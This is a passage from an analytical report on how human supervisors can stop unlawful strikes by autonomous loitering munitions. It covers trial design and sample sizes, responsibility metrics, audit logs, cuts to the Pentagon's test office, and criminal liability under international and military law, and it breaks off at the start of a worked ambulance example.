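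Adding a second reviewer may not prevent these failures. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss what the automation missed and to follow its wrong directions. The crew members shared a screen and a task. A second reviewer, like a second classifier, adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. The second person should therefore have a different source of information, such as the map of hospitals and relief convoys, and should not see the first person's answer. The two should work at the same time, because reviewing one after the other may use up the time budget, and either should be able to stop the attack.

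*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the investigation found the crew that shot down the Tornado had fired within existing procedures and rules of engagement. A supervisor who mistakenly stops a lawful attack needs an equally clear rule to protect them. But experience in aviation suggests that such a rule will not change behaviour by itself. Many airlines promise not to punish pilots who abandon a landing, yet the Flight Safety Foundation found in 2017 that crews abandoned only about 3% of the approaches that they should have. Commanders would probably also have to make stopping routine, by practising it in every exercise and thanking people for stops that turn out to be unnecessary.

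### The case against intervention

All of these measures make supervisors more willing to stop an attack, which some officers and engineers consider dangerous because supervisors also make mistakes. If unlawful attacks are rare, most of even a good supervisor's stops may be mistaken. For example, if 1 attack in 200 is unlawful, a supervisor who stops 70% of unlawful attacks and only 2% of lawful ones will stop nearly six lawful attacks for every unlawful one. When a weapon is defending against missiles, a single mistaken stop may kill everyone it was protecting.

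The history of air defence supports this objection. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the American frigate Stark, which did not fire back, and 37 sailors died. The Navy then revised its rules of engagement to make clear that captains did not have to wait to be shot at. The Vincennes was operating under those rules when it fired fourteen months later. After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took the Patriot out of the fight, since a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. The restriction did no harm only because Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles at the defended areas.

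Hawley argues that operators can trust automation too little as well as too much, and that they should let the system work during a mass missile attack. This is persuasive when the targets are missiles, few other aircraft are nearby and hesitation is deadly. It is much less persuasive for the four loitering munitions, because wrongly stopping an attack rarely endangers the people who launched it. Their commander can therefore tell the supervisor to stop an attack whenever in doubt. On a ship under attack, the commander should instead agree beforehand with the supervisor on a short list of reasons to stop, such as a track that matches a known airliner.

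## Testing the arrangement and recording what happened

A munition, a display, a radio link and a supervisor can each pass a separate test but still fail to stop an unlawful attack when they work together. Suppose the software raises an alert in 90% of unlawful engagements, supervisors notice alerts in time 80% of the time and judge them correctly 80% of the time, and the link works 90% of the time. If these rates are independent, the arrangement stops about 52% of unlawful engagements (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9).

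### Why separate tests mislead

Improving a single step does not help much. A perfect link would raise the share of unlawful engagements stopped from 52% to 58%, and a supervisor who noticed every alert would raise it to 65%. To reach 90%, each of the four steps would have to succeed about 97% of the time.

The steps can also fail together. Jamming that delays the stop command can also freeze the picture, and smoke that confuses the software can hide the red cross from the supervisor. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, the arrangement would stop 80% of unlawful engagements. If every failure fell on a different engagement, it would stop only 40%, because the four failure rates add up to 60%. The real figure lies somewhere between the two, and the separate rates are not enough to determine it.

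Separate tests also tend to be easier. A supervisor who notices 80% of the alerts from one munition on a quiet afternoon may notice a much smaller share of those from four munitions at the end of a night shift. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to verify before fielding that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. But the directive contains no pass mark. It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so a programme has to find out which threshold applies to it or propose one.

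### An acceptance trial

In a trial of the four loitering munitions, the supervisors should come from the unit that will use the weapon and have only the normal training. They should work full shifts at the real control station, with as many alerts as they would face in combat. Testers should jam the link at times the crew cannot predict. Neither the supervisors nor their commander should know when an unlawful engagement is coming.

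Most of the trial can use simulated munitions connected to the real station, since few armed forces could afford to fly hundreds of munitions at staged ambulances. Testers can then use a smaller number of real flights, with inert warheads and remotely driven vehicles, to check whether the simulated delays and aborts are accurate.

The planted cases should cover malfunctions, changed circumstances and unlawful orders. To test unlawful orders, an officer playing the commander could order attacks on a road that ambulances are using, and tell the supervisor to carry on if they hesitate. Some cases should arrive without an alert, because the software will miss some unlawful attacks in real use.

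Testers need three results:

- **Missed stops** are the unlawful engagements that end in a strike, as a share of all unlawful engagements.
- **Wrong stops** are the lawful engagements that the supervisor halts, as a share of all lawful ones. Without this figure, a supervisor who stopped everything would get a perfect score.
- **Time to stop** runs from the weapon's selection of the target to a measured change in its course. The slow times matter most. If stops take 37 s on average but one in ten takes more than 50 s, the munition hits one ambulance in ten.

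Whenever a test attack that should have been stopped goes ahead, testers should record which step failed, so that engineers know whether to work on the software, the display, the training or the communications link.

### How many trials are enough

If the true rate of missed stops were 5%, the chance of 59 successful stops in a row would be 0.95 to the power of 59, or about 4.8%. After 59 unlawful engagements without a miss, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299. A trial that allows some misses has to be larger:

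| Misses allowed | Unlawful engagements needed to show a rate below 5% | To show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The buyer should choose a row of the table before the trial starts. An arrangement that misses only 1% of unlawful engagements still has a 45% chance of missing at least one in a 59-case trial, so a manufacturer may prefer a longer trial that allows one miss. The manufacturer should not be able to repeat a failed trial until the arrangement passes, because an arrangement that misses 5% would have an even chance of passing the 59-case trial at least once in 14 attempts.

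These numbers hold only for the conditions in the trial. To show a failure rate below 5% separately for ambulances, buses and surrendering soldiers, each with and without jamming, the buyer would need six groups of 59 cases, or 354 in total. The cases should also be spread over many supervisors, because 299 successes by one person are weak evidence of how others would perform. Splitting 299 cases among 20 supervisors would give each about 15.

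A realistic trial takes a long time because unlawful engagements are rare. If 1 engagement in 200 is unlawful, a trial with 299 unlawful engagements needs 59,800 engagements. At the earlier workload of one alert every 200 s from each of four munitions, a supervisor handles 72 an hour, so the trial would take about 830 hours. Making 1 engagement in 20 unlawful cuts that to 83 hours, but people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so the result would be too favourable. A reasonable compromise is to run the main trial at 1 in 20 and a smaller one at 1 in 200, with 59 unlawful engagements over about 164 hours, to measure how much worse supervisors do when unlawful engagements are rarer.

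People often missed rare signals in experiments, so few arrangements that depend heavily on a supervisor are likely to pass either of the zero-miss trials. Testers will discover a poor arrangement quickly. For example, the arrangement that stops 52% of unlawful engagements has only about a 4% chance of stopping all of the first five.

Even a failed trial gives the commander a figure to plan with. If 1 engagement in 200 would be unlawful and the supervisor stops 52% of those, about 1 in 415 ends in an unlawful strike. The force can then narrow the area, switch to approval mode or reject the weapon. Lawyers conducting the weapons review can make their approval depend on the measured rate.

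### How much the supervisor changes the outcome

The trial also produces the data for Douer and Meyer's responsibility measure, which estimates how much of the outcome the human determines. For a weapon that labels vehicles and a supervisor who can overrule it, the formula is:

responsibility = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the outcome for a vehicle, either an attack or no attack. Y is the machine's label, either "target" or "not a target". H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For two outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), which is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 when both outcomes are equally likely. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the label is known. In the model, the human accounts for all of this remaining uncertainty.

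Suppose the munitions examine 100 vehicles and label 50 of them "target", and the supervisor stops 10 of those 50 attacks. The munitions then attack 40 of the 100 vehicles, so H(Z) is 0.97. Among the vehicles labelled "target", 20% are not attacked, so the entropy is 0.72. Among the others the outcome is certain, so the entropy is 0. The average is 0.36, and the supervisor's share is 0.36 ÷ 0.97, or 37%.

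| What the supervisor does with the 50 proposed attacks | Share of responsibility |
|---|---|
| Stops none | 0% |
| Stops one, the only ambulance | 7% |
| Stops 10 | 37% |
| Tosses a coin for each and stops 25 | 62% |

The measure doesn't assess how well people use their influence, so the supervisor who makes no mistakes scores 7% and the one who tosses a coin scores 62%. Testers must also include the vehicles that the munitions rejected. If they include only the 50 labelled "target", the label never varies, and a supervisor who stops a single attack scores 100%.

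In the model, the human's share depends mainly on how well the human and the machine can each tell targets from other objects. The share falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as good at this as the human, and it is close to zero when the machine is three times as good. It rises again if the two weigh mistakes very differently, for example because the supervisor considers hitting a civilian far worse than the software's designers did. The model leaves out time pressure, so approval mode and veto mode get the same score.

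Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the predictions in two laboratory experiments. In the first, 60 students acted as factory inspectors. They saw rectangles of different lengths and decided which came from a longer, "defective" group, while a red or green light showed an automated system's classification. The researchers made the task easy for half the students and hard for the rest, and every student worked with both an accurate and a less accurate system.

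| Student's own accuracy | System's accuracy | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were fairly close except for students who had a hard task and an accurate system. These students relied on their own judgement much more than they should have, and did worse than if they had simply followed the light. A buyer who required a minimum share could therefore encourage supervisors to interfere without good reason. A share close to zero is a warning only if the trial also shows many missed stops.

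Students judging rectangles had 30 seconds for each, and nobody's life depended on the answer, so the percentages will not apply to a control station. The measure is also an average over many decisions, so an investigator cannot use it to determine how far a supervisor was responsible for a particular strike on an ambulance.

### What the record must contain

To investigate a particular strike, people need a record from which they can reconstruct it second by second.

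| Question | What to record | In the ambulance case |
|---|---|---|
| What did the weapon sense and decide? | Sensor data, labels with scores, target selection, every change of state | The camera picture, "troop carrier 81%, ambulance 14%", selection at 0 s |
| What could the supervisor see? | A copy of the screen, with the age of each item and any other alerts waiting | The picture reached the screen at 2 s; one other alert was open |
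| What did the supervisor do? | Every input and spoken order, with its time | Opened the picture at 12 s, pressed "reject" at 32 s |
| Could a stop have worked? | Heartbeats in both directions, the calculated deadline, each confirmation | Link working; deadline 45 s; "breaking off" at 36 s |
| What was the weapon allowed to do? | Software version, target profile, mode, area, time limit, and who set them | Veto mode, 5 km by 5 km, signed by the commander |

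If an attack in veto mode goes ahead because the supervisor did nothing, a log of button presses will be blank. Investigators need the copy of the screen and the record of heartbeat signals to tell whether the supervisor ignored the ambulance, was dealing with another alert, or had lost the link.

The record also depends on accurate clocks. A stop command that reached the munition after 46 s was in time, but 48 s was too late. If the clocks in the munition and the control station differ by 3 s, investigators may be unable to tell whether a command arrived in time. The station should measure the difference before launch and at intervals during the flight.

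The explosion usually destroys the munition's stored data, so the munition has to transmit the most important data before impact. Because jamming may prevent this, the munition could pass a short summary to another munition outside the jammed zone, or carry a protected memory unit like an aircraft's flight recorder, which would add weight. If part of the record is missing, the log should show when the gap began and ended.

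The US Department of Defense's directive makes the Pentagon's test office responsible for setting standards for data collection after fielding, but it does not list what a log must contain. A buyer who wants logs to record the items in the table should put them in the contract.

### Protecting the record and deciding who may read it

The people with the most reason to alter a record can often reach it first. One defence is to add a hash to each entry, a short code calculated from the previous entry. Anyone who changes an old entry then has to recalculate every later code, and comparing the record with an earlier copy will reveal the change. The station should therefore send copies, or at least the latest code, every few minutes to a custodian outside the commander's unit. Hashes cannot detect that a sensor recorded a false reading, and they do not help if somebody destroys the only copy.

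A full record would also be valuable to an enemy. It would show what the recognition software mistakes for a tank, how much jamming the link can withstand and how late the munition can still break off. Armed forces therefore have good reasons to classify it, but they can also use classification to hide an embarrassing mistake. Preparing several versions in advance makes this harder:

| Reader | Version |
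|---|---|
| Safety investigators, military lawyers, prosecutors and an accused person's defence | The full record, with security clearance where necessary |
| Legislators who oversee the armed forces | The full record in a secure room, on request |
| The organisation that runs the ambulance, and victims' families | Times, pictures, orders and the cause, without performance data |
| The public | A summary of each incident, and yearly totals of missed and wrong stops |

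The commander who ordered the attack should have access to the record but should not decide what others see. After the Kunduz attack, the US military published its investigation with parts blacked out, so some disclosure is possible even when secret units take part. But the organisation under investigation chose what to remove. A judge or an inspector from outside the chain of command would be better placed to settle disputes about what to withhold.

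Recording so much could make supervisors act defensively. If they know that prosecutors may study every second, they might stop every attack or avoid any input that could later look like a choice. Aviation addresses a similar problem by keeping some of what crews tell safety investigators out of disciplinary proceedings. An armed force could protect supervisors' statements in the same way, while giving both safety and criminal investigators the machine's data, which may be needed to prove what someone knew.

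### The Pentagon's test office since 2025

The officials who buy a weapon usually want it to pass, so someone else should judge the trial. In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) does this. Congress created the post in 1983, after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an air defence gun, the Sergeant York, failed its tests. The director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress, and approves operational test plans for major programmes and others on an oversight list.

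On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. According to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026), he reduced it from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and abolished two directorates, including the one for emerging technologies. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists 45 posts in January 2026. Its table by unit adds up to only 89 posts before the cuts, perhaps because it leaves out abolished units.

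The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes left it because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them, so the fall overstates the loss of scrutiny. Even so, staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, some in unfamiliar fields. They also lost access to test data for about two months, when work stopped on an outside institute's contract to manage the data. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition. Staff feared that the armed services could use this route to avoid operational tests.

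Hegseth defended the cuts on grounds of speed. He said in November 2025 that the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", and his order projected savings of $300 million a year. Soldiers can die waiting for a weapon that is stuck in testing, and the auditors found that the changes had streamlined some processes. They also identified a greater risk of undetected faults, but no case in which one had reached the troops. Use in the field is nevertheless a poor substitute for testing a stop function, because a unit soon notices if its munitions miss enemy vehicles but may go through hundreds of engagements before it faces an unlawful one and learns whether the supervisor can stop it.

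Congress has pushed back with limited effect. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. Lawmakers also asked for a report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the report was overdue in May 2026. In August, Senator Warren and Representative Norcross (2026), who sit on the armed services committees, asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts. The copy of the House's 2027 defence bill on the website Bill Sponsor has a section on the office's deputy directors, whose senior posts the reorganisation abolished.

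The public also has less access to the office's reports. DOT&E completed its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March, but by 31 July it had removed its annual reports from its website, as Warren and Norcross complained. The law they cite requires an unclassified version for Congress, and they argue that Congress has always intended the public to have one too. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reported that the department described the removal as a security measure. On 17 August, POGO found that the unlinked files were still on the department's site, and it republished them.

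### Retesting after software updates

The results of a successful trial may no longer apply after the system is updated. New recognition software may identify more troop carriers but also mistake more ambulances for them, and a redesigned screen may move the picture that supervisors have learned to check first.

The American directive requires testers to use automated tools such as simulation, whenever feasible, to check that an update has not degraded critical safety features. They must also examine the state transition matrix, which describes how the weapon can move from one operating state to another. If an update removed the transition from "diving" to "breaking off", for example, the stop button would still light up but the munition would continue its attack. A change to this matrix may require a new operational test of the whole system.

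These duties apply to every autonomous weapon, whether or not it is on the oversight list. But the directive relies on DOT&E to direct data collection after fielding and the extra tests for new operating states. DOT&E has only 45 civilian posts and will struggle to do that for weapons whose software changes every month. It might not monitor a fast-track programme at all.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive, which may change these rules. Gallego asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version compressed testing. In December 2025, GAO had recommended involving testers earlier and testing in repeated short rounds, partly with digital twins, which are detailed computer models of a weapon. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations but had carried out none of them by August 2026, according to Warren and Norcross.

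Repeating a trial with 299 unlawful engagements after every update would be impractical and could delay a repair that saves lives, so the amount of retesting can depend on what has changed. For any update, engineers can replay thousands of recorded engagements through the new software overnight and compare its labels for ambulances, buses and other protected vehicles with the old ones. If the update affects the alerts, the display or the stop command, supervisors should also face at least 59 new unlawful engagements, because a replay cannot show how people will react. If it changes the radio or the flight controls, engineers should run new flights with inert warheads.

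Until the tests are complete, the munitions can keep the old software or operate only in approval mode. The same precaution makes sense if the surroundings change, even without a software update, for instance if local hospitals start using armoured ambulances.

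## When a supervisor or commander fails to stop an unlawful attack

The log of a strike on an ambulance might show that the picture reached the supervisor's screen in time, that the link was working, and that nobody pressed "reject". These facts alone would not establish that anyone committed a crime. A court would also ask what the supervisor knew and whether they had the duty and the power to act, and it would ask different questions about the commander.

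| Route | Who is liable | What the prosecutor has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| War crime by omission | The supervisor | A duty to stop the attack, the power to stop it, the harm that followed, and intent or knowledge (in some courts, recklessness) |
| Command responsibility | The commander | A crime by a subordinate, effective control over that subordinate, knowledge or a culpable lack of it, and a failure to take the measures available |
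| Dereliction of duty | Either of them | A military duty, actual or expected knowledge of that duty, and a wilful or careless failure to perform it |

The Rome Statute of 1998 created the International Criminal Court (ICC), which can try war crimes, but the United States, Russia, Israel and Türkiye have not joined it. National courts and courts martial would hear most cases, and they often define the crimes differently from the treaties.

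### Failing to act as a war crime

The supervisor did not launch the munition. This matters because Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute describe unlawful attacks as things people do, such as "launching" or "directing" an attack (Bo, 2022, *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Failing to suspend an attack can breach the duty of precaution in Article 57(2)(b) of the Protocol, but neither treaty makes that breach a crime in itself. The prosecutor therefore has to argue that the supervisor committed the attack by letting it continue, which lawyers call commission by omission.

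Most national legal systems accept that argument in principle. Article 86(1) of the Protocol supports it by obliging states to repress grave breaches, the most serious violations, that result from "a failure to act when under a duty to do so". The position at the ICC is less certain because the drafters of the Rome Statute considered a general provision on omissions but left it out when they could not agree on its requirements. Scholars still disagree about whether the court could convict a supervisor without such a provision.

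The supervisor must have had a personal duty to act. Bo finds some consensus that the duty to suspend an attack binds the individuals who carry it out, but a defence lawyer could argue that watching a munition is not carrying out its attack. An armed force can settle the point with a written order that assigns the supervisor the duty to stop unlawful attacks.

To be criminally responsible for failing to stop an unlawful attack, a supervisor must have had a duty to stop it and been able to do so. Bo's 2023 article *Criminal Responsibility by Omission* treats the ability to supervise, intervene and stop as a precondition of criminal responsibility in at least some uses of autonomous weapons, and calls for a treaty obligation to ensure that people have it. Without that ability, there might be nobody to hold responsible for an attack. If a supervisor needs permission to stop a munition, asks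 for it and is refused, they have done what they could, and the commander who refused is the more obvious defendant.

Finally, an unlawful attack is a grave breach under the Protocol only if it causes death or serious injury. The Rome Statute does not require that result, and has a separate crime of intentionally attacking medical transport that displays a red cross or another recognised emblem. But Bo notes that commission by omission seems to be limited to crimes defined by a result, so this form of liability fits the Protocol better. The prosecutor then has to prove that a stop command would have prevented the deaths. In the ambulance case, that means showing that the supervisor could have given the command by 45 s and that the link would have carried it.

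### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

A supervisor who failed to notice the red cross has usually not committed a war crime. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In the Katanga case of 2014, ICC judges read those words as requiring virtual certainty.

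The ICRC's commentary and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpret the Protocol's word "wilfully" as including recklessness, which means seeing a risk and taking it without justification (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2022). Many continental European systems have a similar category, *dolus eventualis*, for people who foresee a harmful result and accept it. Whether the Rome Statute covers that category is disputed. Ordinary negligence is not enough for these crimes under either treaty, although some states punish certain negligent war crimes under their own law.

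The display determines which of these states of mind a prosecutor can prove. Suppose the screen shows "troop carrier 81%, ambulance 14%" and the picture is blurred. A supervisor who reads both labels and lets the attack continue has knowingly taken a risk of about one in seven of attacking an ambulance. The ICC is unlikely to convict, because that risk is far from virtual certainty, but a court that accepts recklessness might. If the supervisor never read the second label, they were at most negligent.

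Someone who switches off the alerts to avoid seeing them is in a weaker position, because courts can infer knowledge from circumstances, and doing so suggests that the person expected unwelcome information. The prosecutor would still have to persuade the judges that the supervisor knew about this particular attack and was not merely careless about attacks in general.

The commander's knowledge raises a different problem because it is often statistical. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, imagines a general who deploys an autonomous weapon in a city despite knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before. The weapon then destroys a school. The general knew of a risk, but not that the weapon would hit this school. If 1 engagement in 200 is unlawful, a campaign of 1,000 engagements has a 99.3% chance of including at least one unlawful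 attack, so a prosecutor could argue that the general was virtually certain of the result. That argument is probably too broad. An army that fires thousands of shells also knows that a few will go astray, and nobody treats each barrage as an intentional attack on civilians. The argument is stronger if the general knew that the weapon regularly failed in a particular setting and used it there anyway.

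Another gap concerns commanders who send a weapon into an area without aiming at civilians but also without taking enough care to spare them. Neither treaty defines a separate war crime for every indiscriminate attack. The Yugoslavia tribunal and the ICC have dealt with such attacks under the crime of attacking civilians, but Bo observes that an indiscriminate attack typically involves taking a risk of hitting civilians, whereas the crime of attacking civilians involves intending to hit them.

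### Command responsibility

Command responsibility holds superiors responsible for their own failure to prevent or punish crimes by the people under them. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to require commanders to prevent breaches by their forces, suppress and report those that occur, and make sure their forces know the law. A commander who learns that subordinates have committed a breach, or are about to, must take steps to prevent it and, where appropriate, start disciplinary or criminal proceedings. Article 86(2) of the Protocol and Article 28 of the Rome Statute cover commanders who fail to do so.

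| Element | Protocol I, Article 86(2) | Rome Statute, Article 28(a), for military commanders |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship | The breach was committed by a subordinate | The crime was committed by forces under the commander's effective control |
| Knowledge | The superior knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude, that a breach was happening or coming | The commander knew or, in the circumstances, should have known |
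| Measures | The superior did not take all feasible measures within their power | The commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power |
| Causation | Not mentioned | The crime resulted from a failure to exercise control properly |

The leading case on **effective control** is Delalić, which the Yugoslavia tribunal decided in 1998 and on appeal in 2001. It concerned the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia, where guards killed, tortured and raped detainees in 1992. The judges convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp in practice, although the prosecution had no formal document appointing him. They acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who had coordinated local forces and wielded considerable influence, because the evidence did not show that he had authority over the guards. Under the tribunal's test, a superior had effective control if he had the "material ability" to prevent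 or punish the crimes. A commander would meet this test if the supervisor of an autonomous weapon would obey his order to halt an attack, but a staff officer who could only telephone the supervisor and suggest a halt would not.

The two treaties differ over **what a commander should have known**. In Delalić, the tribunal held that superiors had "reason to know" if they had information that put them on notice of possible crimes. Ford, in *Autonomous Weapons and International Law*, gives the tribunal's example of a commander who has heard that some soldiers are violent or unstable, or were drinking before a mission. The tribunal did not convict superiors merely for failing to look for such information. ICC judges were stricter when they confirmed the charges against Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2009. They held that "should have known" requires commanders to inquire actively into what their forces are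 doing.

Bemba's case also produced the best-known ruling on **necessary and reasonable measures**. Bemba led a Congolese rebel movement that sent troops into the Central African Republic in 2002, where they murdered, raped and pillaged. The trial judges convicted him as the troops' commander in 2016. Two years later, the appeals judges acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority held that a commander need not take every conceivable measure, and that judges must not use hindsight to list what the commander might have done. It also found that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties of a remote commander whose troops were in another country.

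A commander of autonomous weapons may also be far away, but if they have a live map and a button that halts all four munitions, using it is plainly a reasonable measure. If the link is jammed, or the commander depends on another country's officials to find out what happened, the reasoning in Bemba gives them more protection. In either case, a commander can do little during an engagement that lasts 50 s. Most reasonable measures come before it, such as assigning fewer munitions to each supervisor, or after it, such as halting the other three munitions and sending the log to investigators.

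### A weapon is not a subordinate

Command responsibility requires a crime by somebody else. A munition that misclassifies an ambulance as a troop carrier and kills someone has not committed a crime, because it has no intent or knowledge. Coco reports that, in the dominant view in international law, even the most advanced autonomous weapons are means of warfare, like a rifle. In 2019 the UN expert group likewise agreed that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines".

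If the commander intended the attack, the prosecutor does not need to rely on command responsibility. For example, a commander who sends munitions to search along a road in order to hit ambulances has committed a war crime using a weapon. Prosecution is harder when the commander was careless or ignored what was happening, and lawyers have proposed several ways to address this.

The most conservative solution is to treat the supervisor as the subordinate, because the supervisor is a person under the commander's authority. The Yugoslavia tribunal has accepted that a subordinate's crime can be an omission. But the prosecutor then has to prove the supervisor's crime, including intent or knowledge, before turning to the commander.

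The Orić case shows how hard it can be to hold a commander responsible for a subordinate's failure to act. Naser Orić commanded Bosnian forces in Srebrenica, where Serb prisoners were beaten and some were killed. The trial judges convicted him partly because military police under his authority had failed to protect the prisoners. The appeals judges acquitted him in 2008 because the trial judges had identified only one culpable subordinate and had not established that this person was criminally responsible, or that Orić knew or had reason to know of the person's conduct. A commander who gives a supervisor a useless screen might likewise escape liability, because the supervisor knew nothing and so committed no crime.

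Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want judges to extend the doctrine by analogy and recognise AI systems as "digital subordinates". They write mainly about software that recommends targets, and would count developers and procurement officers among the possible commanders. Ford, a US Army lawyer, finds some support for a broad reading in dictionary definitions under which a subordinate can be a thing, and in rulings that prosecutors need not name the individual offenders if they can identify the unit. This support is weak because the members of a unit are still people who committed crimes.

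The analogy between autonomous munitions and soldiers partly holds. A commander who can halt a munition can prevent its attacks, much as a commander who can give a soldier orders can prevent the soldier's. A test report showing that the munition often mistakes ambulances for troop carriers resembles a warning that a soldier is violent. In *Autonomous weapons systems*, Corn (2016) describes soldiers as autonomous weapon systems because they exercise their own judgement and because training and responsible command can make their lawful conduct likely but not certain.

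The analogy between a munition and a soldier fails when the munition misidentifies its target. If a soldier sincerely believes that an ambulance is a troop carrier, the soldier has usually committed no war crime, so the commander is not liable under command responsibility. Applying that doctrine to the munition's error would make the commander liable for a machine's mistake but not for the same mistake by a soldier. There may be good reasons for such a rule, since nobody can hold the munition to account, but it would be a new rule. The Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy and requires them to resolve ambiguity in the accused's favour. Even if that provision does not strictly cover forms of liability, it is a strong reason to be cautious about extending command responsibility in this way.

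Ford also notes that effective control assumes that one side gives orders and the other obeys. The more autonomous a weapon is, the more likely it is to do something the commander did not order, and at some point the commander no longer has effective control. The analogy would then fail for the weapons that worry people most.

A legislature could create a new offence for commanders and supervisors who seriously neglect the control of an autonomous weapon, if somebody dies or is badly injured as a result. The offence would not require the machine itself to be guilty of a crime, and people would know the rule in advance. Germany's Code of Crimes against International Law already treats failure to supervise as a separate offence, with up to five years in prison if it is intentional and up to three if it is negligent. The German offence requires a crime by a subordinate, so a new law would have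 to replace that element with an unlawful attack by the weapon.

The hard choice is how much fault the offence should require. Some scholars favour strict liability, which requires none, but Scharf and Bazzy reject it. Strict liability would convict a supervisor who never had a chance to act, and few sensible people would take the job. An offence based on ordinary negligence might lead supervisors to stop every attack that looked slightly odd. Gross negligence is a better threshold because it excuses an isolated missed alert but covers a commander who ignores a failed weapons trial. Enough states would need time to pass such laws, and the laws would not apply to earlier attacks.

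### Dereliction of duty

Military disciplinary law can punish carelessness that the law of war crimes does not cover, even if no one else committed a crime. Under the US *Manual for Courts-Martial*, a service member is guilty of dereliction if they had certain duties, knew or reasonably should have known of them, and failed to perform them, wilfully or through neglect or culpable inefficiency. The duty can come from a treaty, a regulation, an order, a standard procedure or the custom of the service. In the 2019 edition, careless dereliction that results in death carries up to 18 months' confinement, and wilful dereliction up to two years. British law also makes it an offence for members of the armed forces to perform a duty negligently, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

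The American manual does not treat people as derelict if they tried to do the job but were not capable of it. A supervisor who studied the picture carefully and still mistook the ambulance for a troop carrier is therefore not derelict, though one who missed it because he was watching a film probably is. If trained supervisors in the acceptance trial missed 20% of such alerts while doing their best, missing one is weak evidence of neglect. Bo and colleagues add that automation bias, complex interfaces and opaque software can keep people from becoming aware of a risk, which makes negligence harder to prove.

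In the closest historical case, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994, killing all 26 people aboard. The crew of an AWACS radar aircraft was responsible for controlling the airspace but did not intervene. The Air Force court-martialled one person, Captain Jim Wang, who had led the aircraft's controllers. The court acquitted him of dereliction of duty in June 1995. Investigators had found widespread confusion about who was responsible for the helicopters. Written orders should therefore specify which munitions a supervisor is watching, what the supervisor must check before each attack and when the supervisor must stop one.

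Discipline has weaknesses as a response to civilian deaths. The armed force that ran the operation decides whom to punish, and the penalty may be only a reprimand. The public may never see a trial, as happened after the attack on the Kunduz hospital. Punishment may also fall only on the most junior person, even if the commander gave that person too many munitions to watch. Regulations that set a maximum number of munitions per supervisor would make it possible to charge the commander with dereliction for that assignment.

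Some cases could lead to more serious charges. Bo and colleagues mention that in the United States, ordinary laws on negligent killing could cover some conduct in war. Soldiers are immune from domestic prosecution only for acts of war that comply with IHL.

### How the design affects liability

A prosecutor has to prove what the supervisor knew and could do, so choices that engineers made years earlier can determine the result.

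| Design choice | Effect on knowledge | Effect on the power to act |
|---|---|---|
| Alert that states the problem, such as "possible red cross" | Strong evidence, once the supervisor has opened it | None by itself |
| Confidence scores without an alert | At most, evidence that the supervisor saw a risk | None by itself |
| Stop command that needs no permission and is confirmed on screen | None by itself | Shows that the supervisor could have prevented the strike |
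| Stop command that needs the commander's permission | Can give the commander knowledge too, if the supervisor explains the request | Gives the power to the commander |
| Time budget that is too short | No time to understand the picture | No time for the order to arrive |
| Many alerts at once | The supervisor may not have reached this one | The supervisor may have been busy with another |

An alert can appear on the screen without the supervisor understanding it, so a log showing that they opened the picture and enlarged the vehicle is better evidence of understanding than the alert alone.

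A well-equipped supervisor is therefore more exposed to prosecution than one whose screen shows nothing. Boutin (2021), in *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, warns that operators may have too little real control over these weapons to meet the mental element. Sparing such supervisors criminal liability is fair to them, but it becomes a problem when the armed force presents the same people to lawyers and the public as the safeguard that keeps its attacks lawful.

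### The ambulance in three versions

In each version, the munition selects the ambulance at 0 s, a stop order can prevent the strike only if given by 45 s, and the impact at 50 s kills the people inside.

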